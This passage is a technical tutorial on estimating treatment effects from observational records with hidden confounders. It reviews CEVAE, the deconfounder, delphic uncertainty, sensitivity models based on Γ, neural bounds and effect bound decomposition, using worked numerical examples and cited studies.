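They then gave the linear version one more latent dimension than it needed. From some starting weights, it converged to a wrong effect but scored as well on the training objective as a model with the right effect, so fit could not identify the correct model. Such failures were rare with random starting weights, because these networks tend to leave unneeded latent dimensions unused.

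Two other changes caused more persistent errors:

- **A confounder with two values.** CEVAE's Gaussian latent variable gave reasonable estimates that did not converge to the truth, although an exact formula did. A version with a two-valued latent variable could succeed but sometimes got stuck during training.
- **Near-copies among the proxies.** Reconstructing the proxies then dominated the training objective. The latent variable became a summary of the proxies, and the estimate converged to the one from adjusting for them directly, like the 0.28 in the grip-test example.

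Halving the weight on proxy reconstruction fixed the problem with near-copies. Reducing it much further made CEVAE stop using the proxies and give the same estimate as if there were no confounding. On data modelled on the IHDP children, with one covariate hidden, no weight was reliably right. When the proxies were images of digits, a weight of 0.05 gave almost the correct effect, but 0.1 and 0.01 did not. Rissanen and Marttinen could tell which weight worked because they knew the true effect, but a hospital would not know it.

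*Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (2021) likewise reports that CEVAE did not reliably recover the confounder on fairly simple synthetic data. These failures undercut CEVAE's main attraction, which was that a flexible network could remove the need to know the confounder's form. Proxies can still be useful, since the exact formulas worked where their assumptions held.

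### Many treatments at once

Another idea is to infer the confounder from the treatments themselves. If doctors choose among dozens of drugs and sturdier patients get more of them, a patient's prescriptions are some evidence of how sturdy the patient is. In *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018), Wang and Blei proposed a method based on this idea, called the deconfounder. It fits a factor model, in which a few latent variables explain why the treatments occur together, and infers those variables for each patient. It then adjusts for them as a "substitute confounder". Wang and Blei argued that a good factor model must capture every confounder that affects several treatments, and that researchers can check whether the model is good.

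D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, gave two counterexamples. In the linear one, a hidden variable U affects all the treatments and the outcome. The data don't determine the scale of U, and changing it changes how much of the outcome is attributed to U rather than to the treatments. In a numerical case, the effects that fitted the data equally well ranged from having the wrong sign to being nearly twice the true size. The relative size of this range doesn't necessarily shrink as the number of treatments grows.

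D'Amour's other counterexample gives researchers more information by assuming that the factor model is unique, so they know how U and the treatments vary together. They also know how the outcome and the treatments vary together, but not how U and the outcome are related among patients with the same treatments. Suppose half the patients on a certain combination of drugs have U, and 60 percent of patients on it recover. The recovery rate could be 100 percent with U and 20 percent without it, or the reverse. If 20 percent of the whole population has U, giving everyone this combination would lead to a recovery rate of 36 percent in the first case and 84 percent in the second. D'Amour proves that without restrictions on the outcome model, the effects are not identifiable in this setting unless the observed rates already equal the causal ones.

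A very long list of treatments might reveal U exactly. In a reply to other critics, Wang and Blei (2019) say their identification results require the factor model to pinpoint the substitute confounder, as it can when the number of treatments goes to infinity. But overlap then fails. If the prescriptions reveal whether a patient is sturdy, sturdy and non-sturdy patients never share the same prescriptions, so nobody can compare different treatments at the same value of U. *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019) makes this objection and adds that the restrictions on the outcome that would avoid this problem may severely limit where the method applies.

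Wang and Blei later added two assumptions, and *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020) accepts that these are sufficient. Its somewhat uncharitable summary of the amended claim is that a factor model can recover U if U follows a factor model that the treatments determine. The deconfounder is therefore valid under assumptions that can't be confirmed from the records. It also needs more than one treatment, so it can't be applied to the patient table, which has only one.

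### What newer models assume about U

Liu and Wong (2025) present CausalBGM, a Bayesian model of this type, in *An AI-powered Bayesian generative modeling approach for causal inference in observational studies*. It divides the latent variables into four groups: those that affect both treatment and outcome, only the outcome, only the treatment, or neither. All four groups also generate the recorded covariates. Three Bayesian neural networks model the covariates, the treatment and the outcome, and every latent variable has a standard Gaussian prior. The model produces an interval for each person's treatment effect. CEVAE's original experiments did not report such intervals.

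These intervals depend on the assumption that no confounding remains once the shared latent variables are known. In practice, the covariates must contain enough information about the confounder. If they do, CausalBGM could be a good way to condense hundreds of measurements into a few. In the patient table, everyone has the same covariates, so the covariate network provides no information about who was sturdy, and the treatment and outcome networks can fit worlds A and B equally well. Liu and Wong also start training from the estimates of an earlier method, because training from scratch often converged poorly. The starting weights mattered a lot in Rissanen and Marttinen's two-dimensional example, so an interval from one starting point may leave out other solutions that fit just as well.

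Another approach trains a network on many simulated data sets with known effects and then applies it to real records. The simulator serves as the prior. Suppose that among the simulated data sets matching the hospital's records, 70 percent had an effect of 0.6 and 30 percent had an effect of 0. A network trained to minimise squared error would learn to predict the average, 0.42. More simulations would bring its prediction closer to 0.42 but would not reveal the hospital's true effect.

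### Delphic uncertainty

One can also measure how much the answer varies between worlds that fit the same records, without trying to find U. This variance is called delphic uncertainty. Pace and colleagues define each such "compatible world" as a hidden variable with its distribution, a rule by which doctors act on it, and a model of how patients respond. If worlds A and B were the only compatible worlds and equally probable, the delphic variance of the treatment effect would be 0.3² = 0.09.

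Nobody can list every compatible world, so Pace and colleagues train a modest number by variational inference. In each world, an encoder maps a patient's history to a distribution over the hidden variable. Other networks use this variable to predict the doctors' decisions and the patient's later outcomes. As in CEVAE, training rewards accurate prediction and penalises departures from a Gaussian prior. The worlds differ in the number of hidden dimensions (from 1 to 16) and the variance of the prior (0.01, 0.1 or 1). Each world also contains five models trained on resampled data, and the disagreement between these models gives the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

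A program that learns a treatment policy can then subtract a multiple of the delphic uncertainty from the estimated value of each action. This makes it less likely to choose treatments whose apparent benefit depends on the hidden confounder.

Pace and colleagues tested the penalty on a simulation of sepsis patients, 20 percent of whom had diabetes. The simulated doctors knew which patients had diabetes, but the records didn't include this. They measured confounding as the largest ratio between the probabilities that patients with and without diabetes get a given treatment. When this ratio was 46, the policies scored as follows on a scale from 0 to 100.

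| How the program learned its policy | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Trial and error in the simulator itself | 67.8 |
| Imitating the doctors | 38.5 |
| Standard learning from records | 31.1 |
| The same, with the delphic penalty | 54.9 |
| Excluding actions above a delphic threshold | 24.6 |

The penalty recovered much of the loss from learning from records, although using the same uncertainty as a cutoff did worse than ignoring it.

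The gains were smaller on real records of about 33,000 stays in a Swiss intensive care unit. Pace and colleagues hid up to 14 recorded variables, such as age and diagnoses, from the learning program but used them to evaluate its policy. With all 14 hidden, the policy scored 62.2 with the penalty and 59.3 without it. With none hidden, it scored 67.6 with the penalty and 68.2 without it, a difference within the margin of error. Six clinicians also compared treatment choices for invented patient histories. They tended to prefer the penalised policy to imitation when much was hidden, but preferred imitation when they could see more about the patient.

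### Does it detect confounding?

Pace and colleagues say that their measure, delphic uncertainty, captures bias due to hidden confounders, and that without confounding, the trained worlds should produce similar results. In the sepsis simulation, delphic uncertainty increased with the strength of confounding and was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effect depended on diabetes.

But the definition doesn't support this reading. The set of compatible worlds depends only on the distribution of the records, which is the same in worlds A and B, so both worlds are compatible whichever one is true. With the same weights on the worlds, the delphic variance is 0.09 in both cases. The paper's own example also shows this, since its two worlds have identical data but only one is confounded.

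The experiment gave a different impression because Pace and colleagues varied the confounding by changing how strongly the simulated doctors responded to diabetes, which also changed the records. They left the patients' responses alone. Repeated decisions about the same patient may also have helped, since earlier treatments and responses provide some evidence of a lasting condition, as proxies do. A stricter test would generate identical records from a confounded and an unconfounded simulator. Any difference in delphic uncertainty would then be due to randomness in training.

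The full measure can show how much confounding could matter. In the table, 400 of the 500 treated patients recovered, and the other 500 patients might have had any recovery rate under treatment, so the recovery rate if everyone were treated could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. If only 100 of the 1,000 patients had received the treatment, and 80 of them had recovered, the range would be 0.08 to 0.98. It is wider because fewer patients received the treatment, whatever the doctors' reasons were. Avoiding treatments with a wide range may well be a sensible precaution in intensive care, but a program that does so hasn't found a confounder.

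The measure that researchers can compute also depends on which worlds they train. Pace and colleagues used 10 worlds for the sepsis data and 15 for the hospital records, because adding more barely changed the average. The average is therefore stable for worlds of this design, but they may not cover the compatible worlds. Nothing in the training encourages them to differ, so they could all converge on similar answers, as the members of a deep ensemble sometimes do.

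*CTP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) deliberately searches for models that disagree. It fits a model that predicts how chronic diseases such as Alzheimer's progress, then retrains a group of copies to keep matching the observed patients while differing as much as possible in what they predict under a treatment. The highest and lowest predictions serve as bounds. With the patient table, sufficiently flexible copies would move towards effects of −0.2 and 0.8, whereas worlds that differ only in their priors might all stay near 0.6. The search can still miss extreme cases, because it assumes that all the models that fit form one connected region, and it may not reach the edges of that region.

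Pace and colleagues say their method has the advantage of needing less expert judgement than sensitivity analysis, which requires someone to state how strong the hidden confounding could be. Their method still depends on a judgement about that strength, but the judgement is implicit in the priors, the network designs and the training penalty. A doctor would find it much harder to argue about whether a 16-dimensional hidden variable should have a prior variance of 0.1 than about whether sturdy patients were four times as likely to get the treatment.

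## What can be said if the strength of hidden confounding is bounded?

In sensitivity analysis, you assume a limit on how strongly hidden variables influenced who got the treatment, then use the records to calculate a range of possible effects. For the patient table, the effect lies between 0.40 and 0.70 if hidden variables at most doubled or halved the odds of treatment. If they changed the odds by a factor of up to four, the range is 0 to 0.75. The unexplained variance helps determine how wide the range is, but you can't use it to choose the limit.

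*Interval Estimation of Individual-Level Causal Effects Under Unobserved Confounding* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2018) traces the idea to Jerome Cornfield and colleagues, who argued in 1959 that a hidden cause of both smoking and lung cancer would have to be unrealistically strong to explain away the evidence.

### A limit on the odds of treatment

The odds of treatment are the probability of getting it divided by the probability of not getting it. In 2006 the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed the marginal sensitivity model, which compares a patient's nominal odds, based on the recorded covariates alone, with the true odds, which also depend on the hidden variables. The model assumes that

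1/Γ ≤ true odds / nominal odds ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the patient table, the nominal odds of treatment are 1 to 1. If Γ is 2, the true odds lie between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, so every patient's probability of treatment was between 1/3 and 2/3. If Γ is 4, it was between 20 and 80 percent. Doctors in world B treated 80 percent of sturdy patients and 20 percent of the others, so 4 is the smallest Γ that allows this world. Worlds A and C have a Γ of 1, because doctors there tossed a coin to decide whom to treat.

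The model doesn't limit how strongly the hidden variables affect recovery. You also don't have to say how many there are, as Dorn and Guo (2021) point out in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*.

An older model by Paul Rosenbaum compares the odds of treatment for any two patients with the same covariates. In world B, these odds are 4 for a sturdy patient and 1/4 for any other patient, so Rosenbaum's factor, the ratio of the two, is 16. The same bound can therefore be cautious in one model and too small in the other.

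### From odds to a range of effects

A treated patient whose probability of treatment was 1/3 stands for three patients, because two similar patients went untreated for each one treated. If you weight every treated patient by the inverse of their true probability of treatment, the weighted recovery rate is the rate you would see if everyone were treated. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but Γ limits them. If e is the nominal propensity score, then

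1 + (1 − e)/(Γe) ≤ weight ≤ 1 + Γ(1 − e)/e

For the patient table with Γ = 2, each weight is between 1.5 and 3. To find the highest possible recovery rate under treatment, Kallus and colleagues give the largest weight to patients who recovered and the smallest to those who didn't, then divide by the total weight:

(400 × 3) / (400 × 3 + 100 × 1.5) = 0.889

Swapping the weights gives the lowest rate, 0.667. The same calculation for the untreated row gives a range of 0.111 to 0.333. The effect is therefore between 0.667 − 0.333 = 0.33 and 0.889 − 0.111 = 0.78.

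For a numerical outcome, such as a health score, you sort the patients by outcome. The highest average comes from giving everyone above some cut-off the largest weight and everyone below it the smallest, so you only have to search for the best cut-off.

Jesson and colleagues rewrite this bound in terms of residuals, the differences between the outcomes and their mean μ:

highest average = μ + S / (k + P)

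Here P is the share of outcomes above the cut-off, and S is the average residual when the residual of every outcome below the cut-off is counted as zero. The constant k is the smallest weight divided by the gap between the largest and smallest weights, here 1.5/1.5 = 1. Among the treated patients, P is 0.8 and each recovery has a residual of 0.2, so S is 0.16, which again gives a bound of 0.8 + 0.16/1.8 = 0.889. For a yes-or-no outcome, S equals the unexplained variance.

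This range contains the true effect if Γ is right, but it is too wide. With the weights that gave 0.889, the 500 treated patients would stand for 400 × 3 + 100 × 1.5 = 1,350 patients, but the hospital had only 1,000. Dividing by the total weight hides the discrepancy. We can rule this out by requiring the weights to total 1,000, so that the reweighted shares of patients who do and don't recover add up to one. If the 100 treated patients who didn't recover each have a weight of 1.5, they stand for 150 patients, which leaves 850 recoveries. If they each have a weight of 3, they stand for 300, which leaves 700. The recovery rate under treatment is then between 0.70 and 0.85. By the same argument, the rate without treatment is between 0.15 and 0.30, so the effect is between 0.40 and 0.70.

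| Γ | Range without the extra requirement | Range with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.33 to 0.78 | 0.40 to 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.00 to 0.88 | 0.00 to 0.75 |
| 10 | −0.43 to 0.95 | −0.12 to 0.78 |
| No limit | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.8 |

At Γ = 4, the looser formula allows an effect of 0.88, although the true effect cannot exceed 0.8 under any amount of hidden confounding. Both formulas correctly allow an effect of zero there, because world B fits the records.

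Statisticians call a range sharp if every value in it could arise in some world that matches the records and respects the assumed limit. Dorn and Guo worked out the sharp range for this model. They also proved that the worst cases for the treated and untreated averages can occur in the same world, so you can simply subtract one from the other. Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues (2023), in *B-Learner*, use an equivalent formula. It says that if the untreated patients had received the treatment, the highest average outcome they could have had is

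(1/Γ) × μ + (1 − 1/Γ) × (average of the best 1/(Γ + 1) of treated outcomes)

With Γ = 2, the formula uses the best and worst thirds of treated patients. Everyone in the best third recovered, so the highest value is (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9. The worst third had a recovery rate of 0.4, so the lowest value is (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6. Averaging each value with the 0.8 observed among treated patients again gives 0.85 and 0.70.

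Kallus and colleagues called their range sharp, and Jesson and colleagues called theirs tight. The later B-Learner paper, which Kallus and Jesson co-wrote, says that these ranges are valid but not sharp outside special cases. How much wider they are than the sharp range depends on how the outcome is distributed. For the patient table at Γ = 2, the looser range is one and a half times as wide as the sharp one. If outcomes followed a bell curve instead, it would be only about 1 percent wider at Γ = 2 and 5 percent wider at Γ = 4.

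The excess can be much larger in studies that estimate one average effect for a varied population. Dorn and Guo give an example in which a recorded covariate strongly predicts the outcome and half the people at every value of it receive the treatment. An earlier method, by Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, allows weights that imply people with high values of the covariate are seldom treated, although the records show that half of them are. Its range can be arbitrarily wider than the sharp one.

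### What the noise contributes

For outcomes that follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ under both treatments, Dorn and Guo derive a simple formula for the sharp range:

apparent effect ± c × σ

where c depends only on Γ. It is 0 at Γ = 1, about 0.55 at Γ = 2 and about 1.05 at Γ = 4. Suppose a drug appears to add 2 points to a health score. If Γ is 2 and σ is 1, the true effect is between 1.45 and 2.55. If σ is 4, it is between −0.18 and 4.18, and the drug might do harm.

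Noise matters because hidden confounding works by sorting patients into treatment groups, which makes little difference when patients with the same records have nearly identical outcomes. The propensity score does not appear in the formula, so in this case poor overlap does not widen the range for a given Γ, although it does make plausible functions disagree.

This may seem to contradict the earlier examples of a useless treatment, where the bias grew as the unexplained variance shrank. The examples below use the same recovery rates, with half the patients treated in each.

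| Apparent effect | Unexplained variance | Range at Γ = 2 | Smallest Γ that allows an effect of zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 to 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.40 to 0.70 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.70 to 0.85 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | None |

With Γ fixed at 2, the range narrows as the unexplained variance falls. In the earlier examples, however, Γ rose from 1 to 4 to 9 because doctors selected sturdy patients more and more strictly. In the last row they treated every sturdy patient and nobody else, which is impossible under any finite Γ.

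Unexplained variance therefore limits the possible bias only if there is already a reason to believe a particular value of Γ. A hospital can trust its estimates if its outcomes are nearly noiseless and it has a good argument that Γ is at most 2.

### Limiting the influence on the outcome too

The marginal sensitivity model lets the hidden variable affect recovery as strongly as the records allow. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, limit the hidden variable's relation to the outcome as well. Their formula applies to linear regression and uses two shares, each between 0 and 1:

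- R²_Y is the share of the unexplained variance in the outcome that the hidden variable accounts for.
- R²_T is the share of the variance in treatment, after adjusting for the covariates, that it accounts for.

The size of the bias is then

|bias| = √(R²_Y × R²_T / (1 − R²_T)) × (sd of unexplained outcome / sd of unexplained treatment)

where sd stands for standard deviation. In world B, sturdiness accounts for all of the unexplained variance in recovery, so R²_Y is 1. It accounts for 0.09 of the 0.25 variance in treatment, so R²_T is 0.36. The standard deviations are √0.16 = 0.4 and √0.25 = 0.5. The bias is therefore √(0.36/0.64) × 0.4/0.5 = 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is the whole apparent effect. If a hidden trait influenced treatment just as strongly but accounted for only a quarter of the unexplained variance in recovery, the bias would be half as large, 0.3.

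The bias is proportional to the noise, measured as the standard deviation of the unexplained outcome. Halving it halves the bias if R²_Y, R²_T and the standard deviation of the unexplained treatment stay the same. We can estimate both standard deviations from the records, but not R²_Y or R²_T.

Cinelli and Hazlett suggest that every regression table should include two summaries of how fragile a result is. The first, the robustness value, is the smallest share of both treatment and outcome that a hidden variable would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero, if it explained the same share of each. For the patient table it is 0.52. The second is the share of the treatment that the hidden variable would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero in the extreme case where it explains everything left over in the outcome. For the patient table it is 0.36, as in world B.

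Their main example is a survey from Darfur, where people injured in attacks on their villages tended to hold more favourable attitudes towards peace, with an estimated effect of 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. Living in the centre of a village could confound this estimate if people there were more likely to be injured and also had different attitudes. If injured people were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, central residents would have to score about 0.4 higher on the scale to explain away the effect. Someone who knows these villages can judge whether a difference that large is believable. Cinelli and Hazlett doubt it, because the villages were small and fairly homogeneous.

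### Neural networks for the bounds

To compute a range for a patient with particular covariates, Kallus and colleagues take a weighted average over similar patients in the data. This works with a few covariates but not with hundreds, and it gives misleading ranges for patients unlike those in the data. Jesson and colleagues replaced the average over similar patients with an ensemble of neural networks:

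1. Train several mixture density networks to predict the distribution of outcomes under each treatment, along with networks that predict the propensity score.
2. For a given patient, draw many outcomes from each network's predicted distribution, sort them and find the cut-off that gives the most extreme average.
3. Combine the results for the two treatments into a lowest and a highest effect for each network.
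4. Average the lowest effects over the networks and subtract two standard deviations. Average the highest effects and add two standard deviations.

Mixture density networks were chosen because hidden confounders can give the outcome distribution several peaks. The range also depends on the distribution's tails, which a single bell curve may describe badly.

The last step adds epistemic uncertainty to the range. In the patient table with Γ = 2 and a known propensity score, this would widen the range from 0.33–0.78 to about 0.26–0.81. With five patients in each row instead of 500, the extra width would be roughly ten times as large. The final interval therefore reflects both scarce data and an assumed amount of hidden confounding, and someone who sees only the interval can't tell which of them made it wide.

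Jesson and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with one covariate and a hidden yes-or-no confounder. Lower outcomes were better. The program recommended treatment only if the whole interval was below zero, and otherwise left the patient untreated. The table gives the error of the resulting policy compared with the best possible one, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 50 data sets of 1,000 training cases each. The values of log Γ correspond to a Γ of about 1.6, 2.7 and 4.5.

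| True log Γ | Error, assuming 0.5 | Error, assuming 1.0 | Error, assuming 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 3.99 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

The error was always lowest when the assumed Γ was right. Assuming too little confounding was much worse than assuming too much. When the true log Γ was 1.5 and the assumed value was 0.5, the error was about thirty times as high as with the correct value. The opposite mistake raised it only from 0.07 to 0.38. This difference arose partly because leaving a patient untreated was fairly safe in the simulation. If patients would die without the drug, assuming too large a Γ could be the worse mistake.

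The older method of Kallus and colleagues had higher errors whenever the assumed Γ was correct, for example 0.52 against 0.13 when log Γ was 1.5. It did slightly better when the assumed Γ was too low.

Another test, HC-MNIST, encoded the single covariate in images of handwritten digits. Each image's digit and brightness determined the covariate, so the networks had to learn it from the pixels. With the correct Γ, the method achieved average losses of −1.40, −1.40 and −1.38 at the three levels of confounding, compared with −1.41 for the best possible policy. The older method could not handle the full set of images. The results show that the networks can handle complicated inputs, but the hidden confounding was the same artificial kind as before.

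In the test on the IHDP children, Jesson and colleagues hid one covariate from the networks. For each child they found the smallest Γ at which the widened interval included zero, so they didn't have to choose Γ in advance. They withheld recommendations for those with the smallest Γ. This led to fewer wrong recommendations than ranking the children by epistemic uncertainty alone, or by the confounding range without the two standard deviations.

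Such a ranking shows how much hidden confounding it would take to overturn a recommendation, but it doesn't measure how much there is. Every patient in the table would get a value of about 4 in both world A and world B. A high value is reassuring if strong confounding is unlikely, but doctors may have selected patients most strictly in the cases where the recommendation looks most secure.

The B-Learner estimates the sharp range and can use any prediction method, including neural networks and random forests. Like the AU-learner for Makarov bounds, it corrects its estimates with each patient's actual outcome. If its model of the outcome's tails is wrong, the range tends to be too wide, which is safer than too narrow. In Oprescu and colleagues' simulations with more than a few hundred cases, it did about as well as a version given the true propensity scores and outcome distributions. On the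 IHDP test, its neural version made almost the same number of wrong recommendations as Jesson and colleagues' method, so the sharper ranges, though more accurate, did not noticeably improve decisions there.

### Who chooses Γ?

The records can't determine Γ, because Worlds A and B produce the same patient table even though Γ is 1 in World A and 4 in World B. Oprescu and colleagues call it "an analyst's choice". A critic could fairly object that an analyst can pick a small Γ to get a positive result or a large one to dismiss it.

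Researchers can report the Γ at which their conclusion changes instead of choosing one. For the patient table, the hospital would say that the treatment helps on average unless hidden variables changed the odds of treatment by a factor of at least 4. Oprescu and colleagues did something similar when they studied whether eligibility for a 401(k) retirement plan increased the wealth of 9,915 Americans. Studies that assume no hidden confounding usually find a strong positive effect. But at a Γ of about 1.8, roughly half of the estimated ranges for individuals included negative effects.

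To judge whether a Γ of 1.8 or 4 is large, researchers often compare it with the influence of the covariates they measured. They leave out one covariate at a time, estimate the propensity score again and see how much each person's odds of treatment change. If leaving out age changes nobody's odds by more than a factor of 1.5, a hidden variable with a Γ of 4 would have to affect the odds of treatment far more than age does.

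Dorn and Guo used this comparison in a study of 668 young American craftsmen and labourers in 1978. Union members appeared to earn about 26 percent more, but skilled workers may have been more likely both to get union jobs and to earn high wages. At Γ = 2, the wage gain was still statistically significant with the sharp range, but the looser method's confidence interval already included zero. Leaving out whether someone was a labourer changed the odds of membership by a factor of at most 1.9, and only leaving out whether they lived in the South could double or halve anyone's odds. Dorn and Guo concluded that skill was unlikely to account for the whole difference. Studies that follow the same workers over time also find a gain, though usually a smaller one.

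The comparison was much less reassuring for hormone replacement therapy. An observational study by the Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, suggested that the therapy lowered blood pressure in women aged roughly 62 to 73. The programme's randomised trial found no significant effect in women over 67. When Kallus and colleagues applied their method to the observational records, the range of possible effects included zero for nearly all the women at a Γ of only 1.22. The most influential measured covariate, whether a woman smoked one to four cigarettes a day, had a factor of 1.17, so a hidden variable only slightly stronger could have produced the apparent benefit.

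Sensitivity analysis worked here, since it exposed a fragile result that a trial failed to support. But the example also shows that measured covariates are a weak guide to how strong hidden ones might be. Someone who assumed that no hidden variable was stronger than the strongest measured one would have set Γ to 1.17, just below the value at which the benefit became doubtful for almost everyone. Hidden variables need not resemble measured ones. Hospitals record what is easy to record, and a doctor's impression of how sturdy a patient looks may influence treatment more than anything in the file.

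Cinelli and Hazlett add that informal comparisons can mislead even if the hidden variable is unrelated to the measured one. Suppose doctors prefer to treat patients who are young or sturdy. Among treated patients, the older ones will then tend to be sturdy, since otherwise the doctors would probably not have treated them. Because age and sturdiness are now related within the treated group, a regression that omits sturdiness also misestimates how age affects recovery. Cinelli and Hazlett instead give a formula for the largest bias that a hidden variable could cause if it were, for example, as strong as gender or twice as strong. The formula corrects the comparison, but an expert must still justify the assumed strength.

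The choice of Γ is therefore a judgement that better statistics won't remove. Leaving out the sensitivity analysis also amounts to choosing a value, usually exactly 1, whereas stating Γ at least gives critics something specific to dispute. Cinelli and Hazlett looked at the papers that three leading political science journals published in 2017. Of the 64 that clearly described a strategy for estimating effects without a randomised experiment, only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

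### Neural methods from 2025 and 2026

*Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) replaces Γ with ρ, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how strongly treatment and outcome are associated for reasons other than the treatment's effect. A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns a distribution by transforming simple random noise, and a copula describes how variables move together, separately from how each one is distributed. The fixed scale is convenient, and researchers can state what they assume about the distribution of the unmeasured causes. They still have to supply ρ, however, and as in the CausalPy simulation, a different value can imply a very different effect from the same records.

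Most methods have to solve a new optimisation problem for every data set and every value of Γ. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) avoids this repeated computation by training a single large network in advance to predict the bounds. Given a new data set, a question about an effect and a value of Γ, the network returns the lowest and highest effect in one pass. It is the first foundation model (a general model that users can apply to new tasks without retraining) for sensitivity analysis, and the approach covers both Rosenbaum's model and Tan's.

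A hospital could use such a network to see within seconds how its range changes as Γ goes from 1 to 10. Since the network predicts the bounds instead of calculating them, its range could be too narrow for records unlike those it was trained on, so it would be worth checking the result with a slower method before an important decision. The hospital still has to provide Γ.

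## Will more data settle the question, or is different data needed?

More records of the same kind will not settle whether the treatment in the patient table works. They bring the plausible outcome functions closer together, but they barely change the range of effects that fit the records. To narrow that range, the hospital needs either a further assumption or a different kind of data, such as a randomised trial or a variable it hasn't recorded.

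The table alone allows any effect between −0.2 and 0.8. The lower end is minus the share of patients whose outcomes count against the treatment. Of all patients, 10 percent recovered without it and 10 percent didn't recover with it. The upper end is the share of the remaining patients, 80 percent. These two shares add up to 1 in any table with a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, so the range always has a width of 1 and includes zero. Data from a million more patients would locate the ends of the range more precisely but wouldn't show whether the treatment helps or harms. Assuming a limit on Γ narrows the range, but more records wouldn't shrink the narrower range to a point either.

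### Choosing which outcomes to measure

If there is no hidden confounding, measuring more outcomes does help, and some outcomes help more than others. *Causal-BALD* (Jesson, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) considers a hospital that knows every patient's covariates and treatment but has to pay to measure each outcome, for example because it requires a biopsy. The hospital can choose whose outcomes to measure but can't assign treatments.

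An obvious choice is the patient whose CATE is most uncertain. But this wastes biopsies on patients without overlap, because a treated patient's biopsy provides no information about untreated outcomes. Jesson and colleagues' preferred score takes this into account:

score = Var[μ_t] × Var[μ¹ − μ⁰] / Var[μ_t′]

Here t is the treatment the patient received, t′ is the other one, and the variances are taken across plausible functions. Suppose patients A and B both received the treatment, and a separate network learns each outcome function.

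| | Patient A | Patient B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of predicted outcome with treatment | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Variance of predicted outcome without treatment | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Variance of estimated effect | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Score | 0.20 | 0.06 |

B's effect is more uncertain, but even perfect knowledge of treated outcomes would leave a variance of 0.08. For A, the variance could fall from 0.05 towards 0.01, so A's biopsy is the better choice.

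Jesson and colleagues tested the score on a synthetic data set, data on the IHDP children, and a set of handwritten digits. For the digits, the program started with 250 outcomes and acquired 55 batches of 50 from a pool of 35,000. Choosing by the score gave more accurate effect estimates than choosing at random, by propensity score, or by the model's uncertainty about the effect's sign. On two of the three data sets, it was also significantly better than choosing by the variance of the predicted outcome alone.

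These results depend on there being no hidden confounding, and Jesson and colleagues warn that the models' uncertainty estimates don't show when this assumption fails. In world B, choosing biopsies well would only make the functions converge on the wrong effect sooner.

### What more records can and cannot remove

A hospital with a wide range of possible effects needs to know how much of the width comes from having too few records. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition*, give a method for working this out:

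1. Find all the distributions that could plausibly have produced the records. This confidence set contains the true distribution with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent.
2. For each distribution in the set, find the lowest and highest effects among all causal models that match it and an assumed causal graph (a diagram of which variables influence which).
3. Take the intersection of these ranges. This inner range is the part that more records will not remove, with high probability.
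4. Take everything that the ranges cover outside the intersection. This outer band is the part that more records may remove.

The inner range is the intersection of the ranges of effects for all distributions in the confidence set. The true distribution is probably in that set, so its range probably contains the inner range. If it does, and the inner range includes both positive and negative effects, then even infinitely many records would not settle the sign of the effect. Delphic uncertainty uses a variance to measure this kind of disagreement between effects that fit the same data.

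In the patient table, the range depends only on the share of patients whose outcomes count against the treatment, which is 20 percent. With 1,000 patients, a 95 percent confidence interval for that share runs from 17.5 to 22.5 percent. If the share is 22.5 percent, the effect could be anywhere from −0.225 to 0.775, and if it is 17.5 percent, anywhere from −0.175 to 0.825.

| Patients | Inner range | Outer band |
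| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | −0.175 to 0.775 | 0.05 at each end |
| 100,000 | −0.198 to 0.798 | 0.005 at each end |

The inner range widens as records accumulate because the hospital can be sure that a wider range will remain however many records it collects. The inner range and outer band together still get narrower.

Rahman and colleagues turn this into a rule for what to do next:

- If the whole range, including the outer band, is above zero, choose the treatment. If it is all below zero, reject it.
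- If the inner range includes effects on both sides of zero, measure new variables or run a trial.
- Otherwise, collect more records.

The last instruction assumes that new records cost less to collect than new variables. Under the rule, researchers would stop collecting records for the patient table, even with only 1,000 patients.

In a simulation with a true effect of 0.24, 1,000 records gave an inner range of −0.26 to 0.56, so under the rule a new variable was needed. Rahman and colleagues added an instrument, a variable that influences the treatment but affects the outcome only through it. The inner range narrowed to 0.02–0.44 and no longer included zero. With a second instrument and 10,000 records, the whole range was above zero at 90 percent confidence, but at 95 percent it started at −0.02. The chosen confidence level can therefore change whether the rule recommends a treatment.

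### The family-size study

Rahman and colleagues also applied the method to about 92,000 American family records that the economists Joshua Angrist and William Evans had used. The treatment is having more than two children, and the outcome is whether the mother works. The question is whether the share of mothers who work would change if every mother in the study had more than two children.

The instrument is whether a family's first two children are the same sex. Parents of two boys or two girls are more likely to have a third child, and the sex of the children is close to random.

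| Records | Instrument included | Inner range for the probability of working |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | No | 0.20 to 0.87 |
| 92,000 | No | 0.14 to 0.87 |
| 1,000 | Yes | 0.32 to 0.77 |

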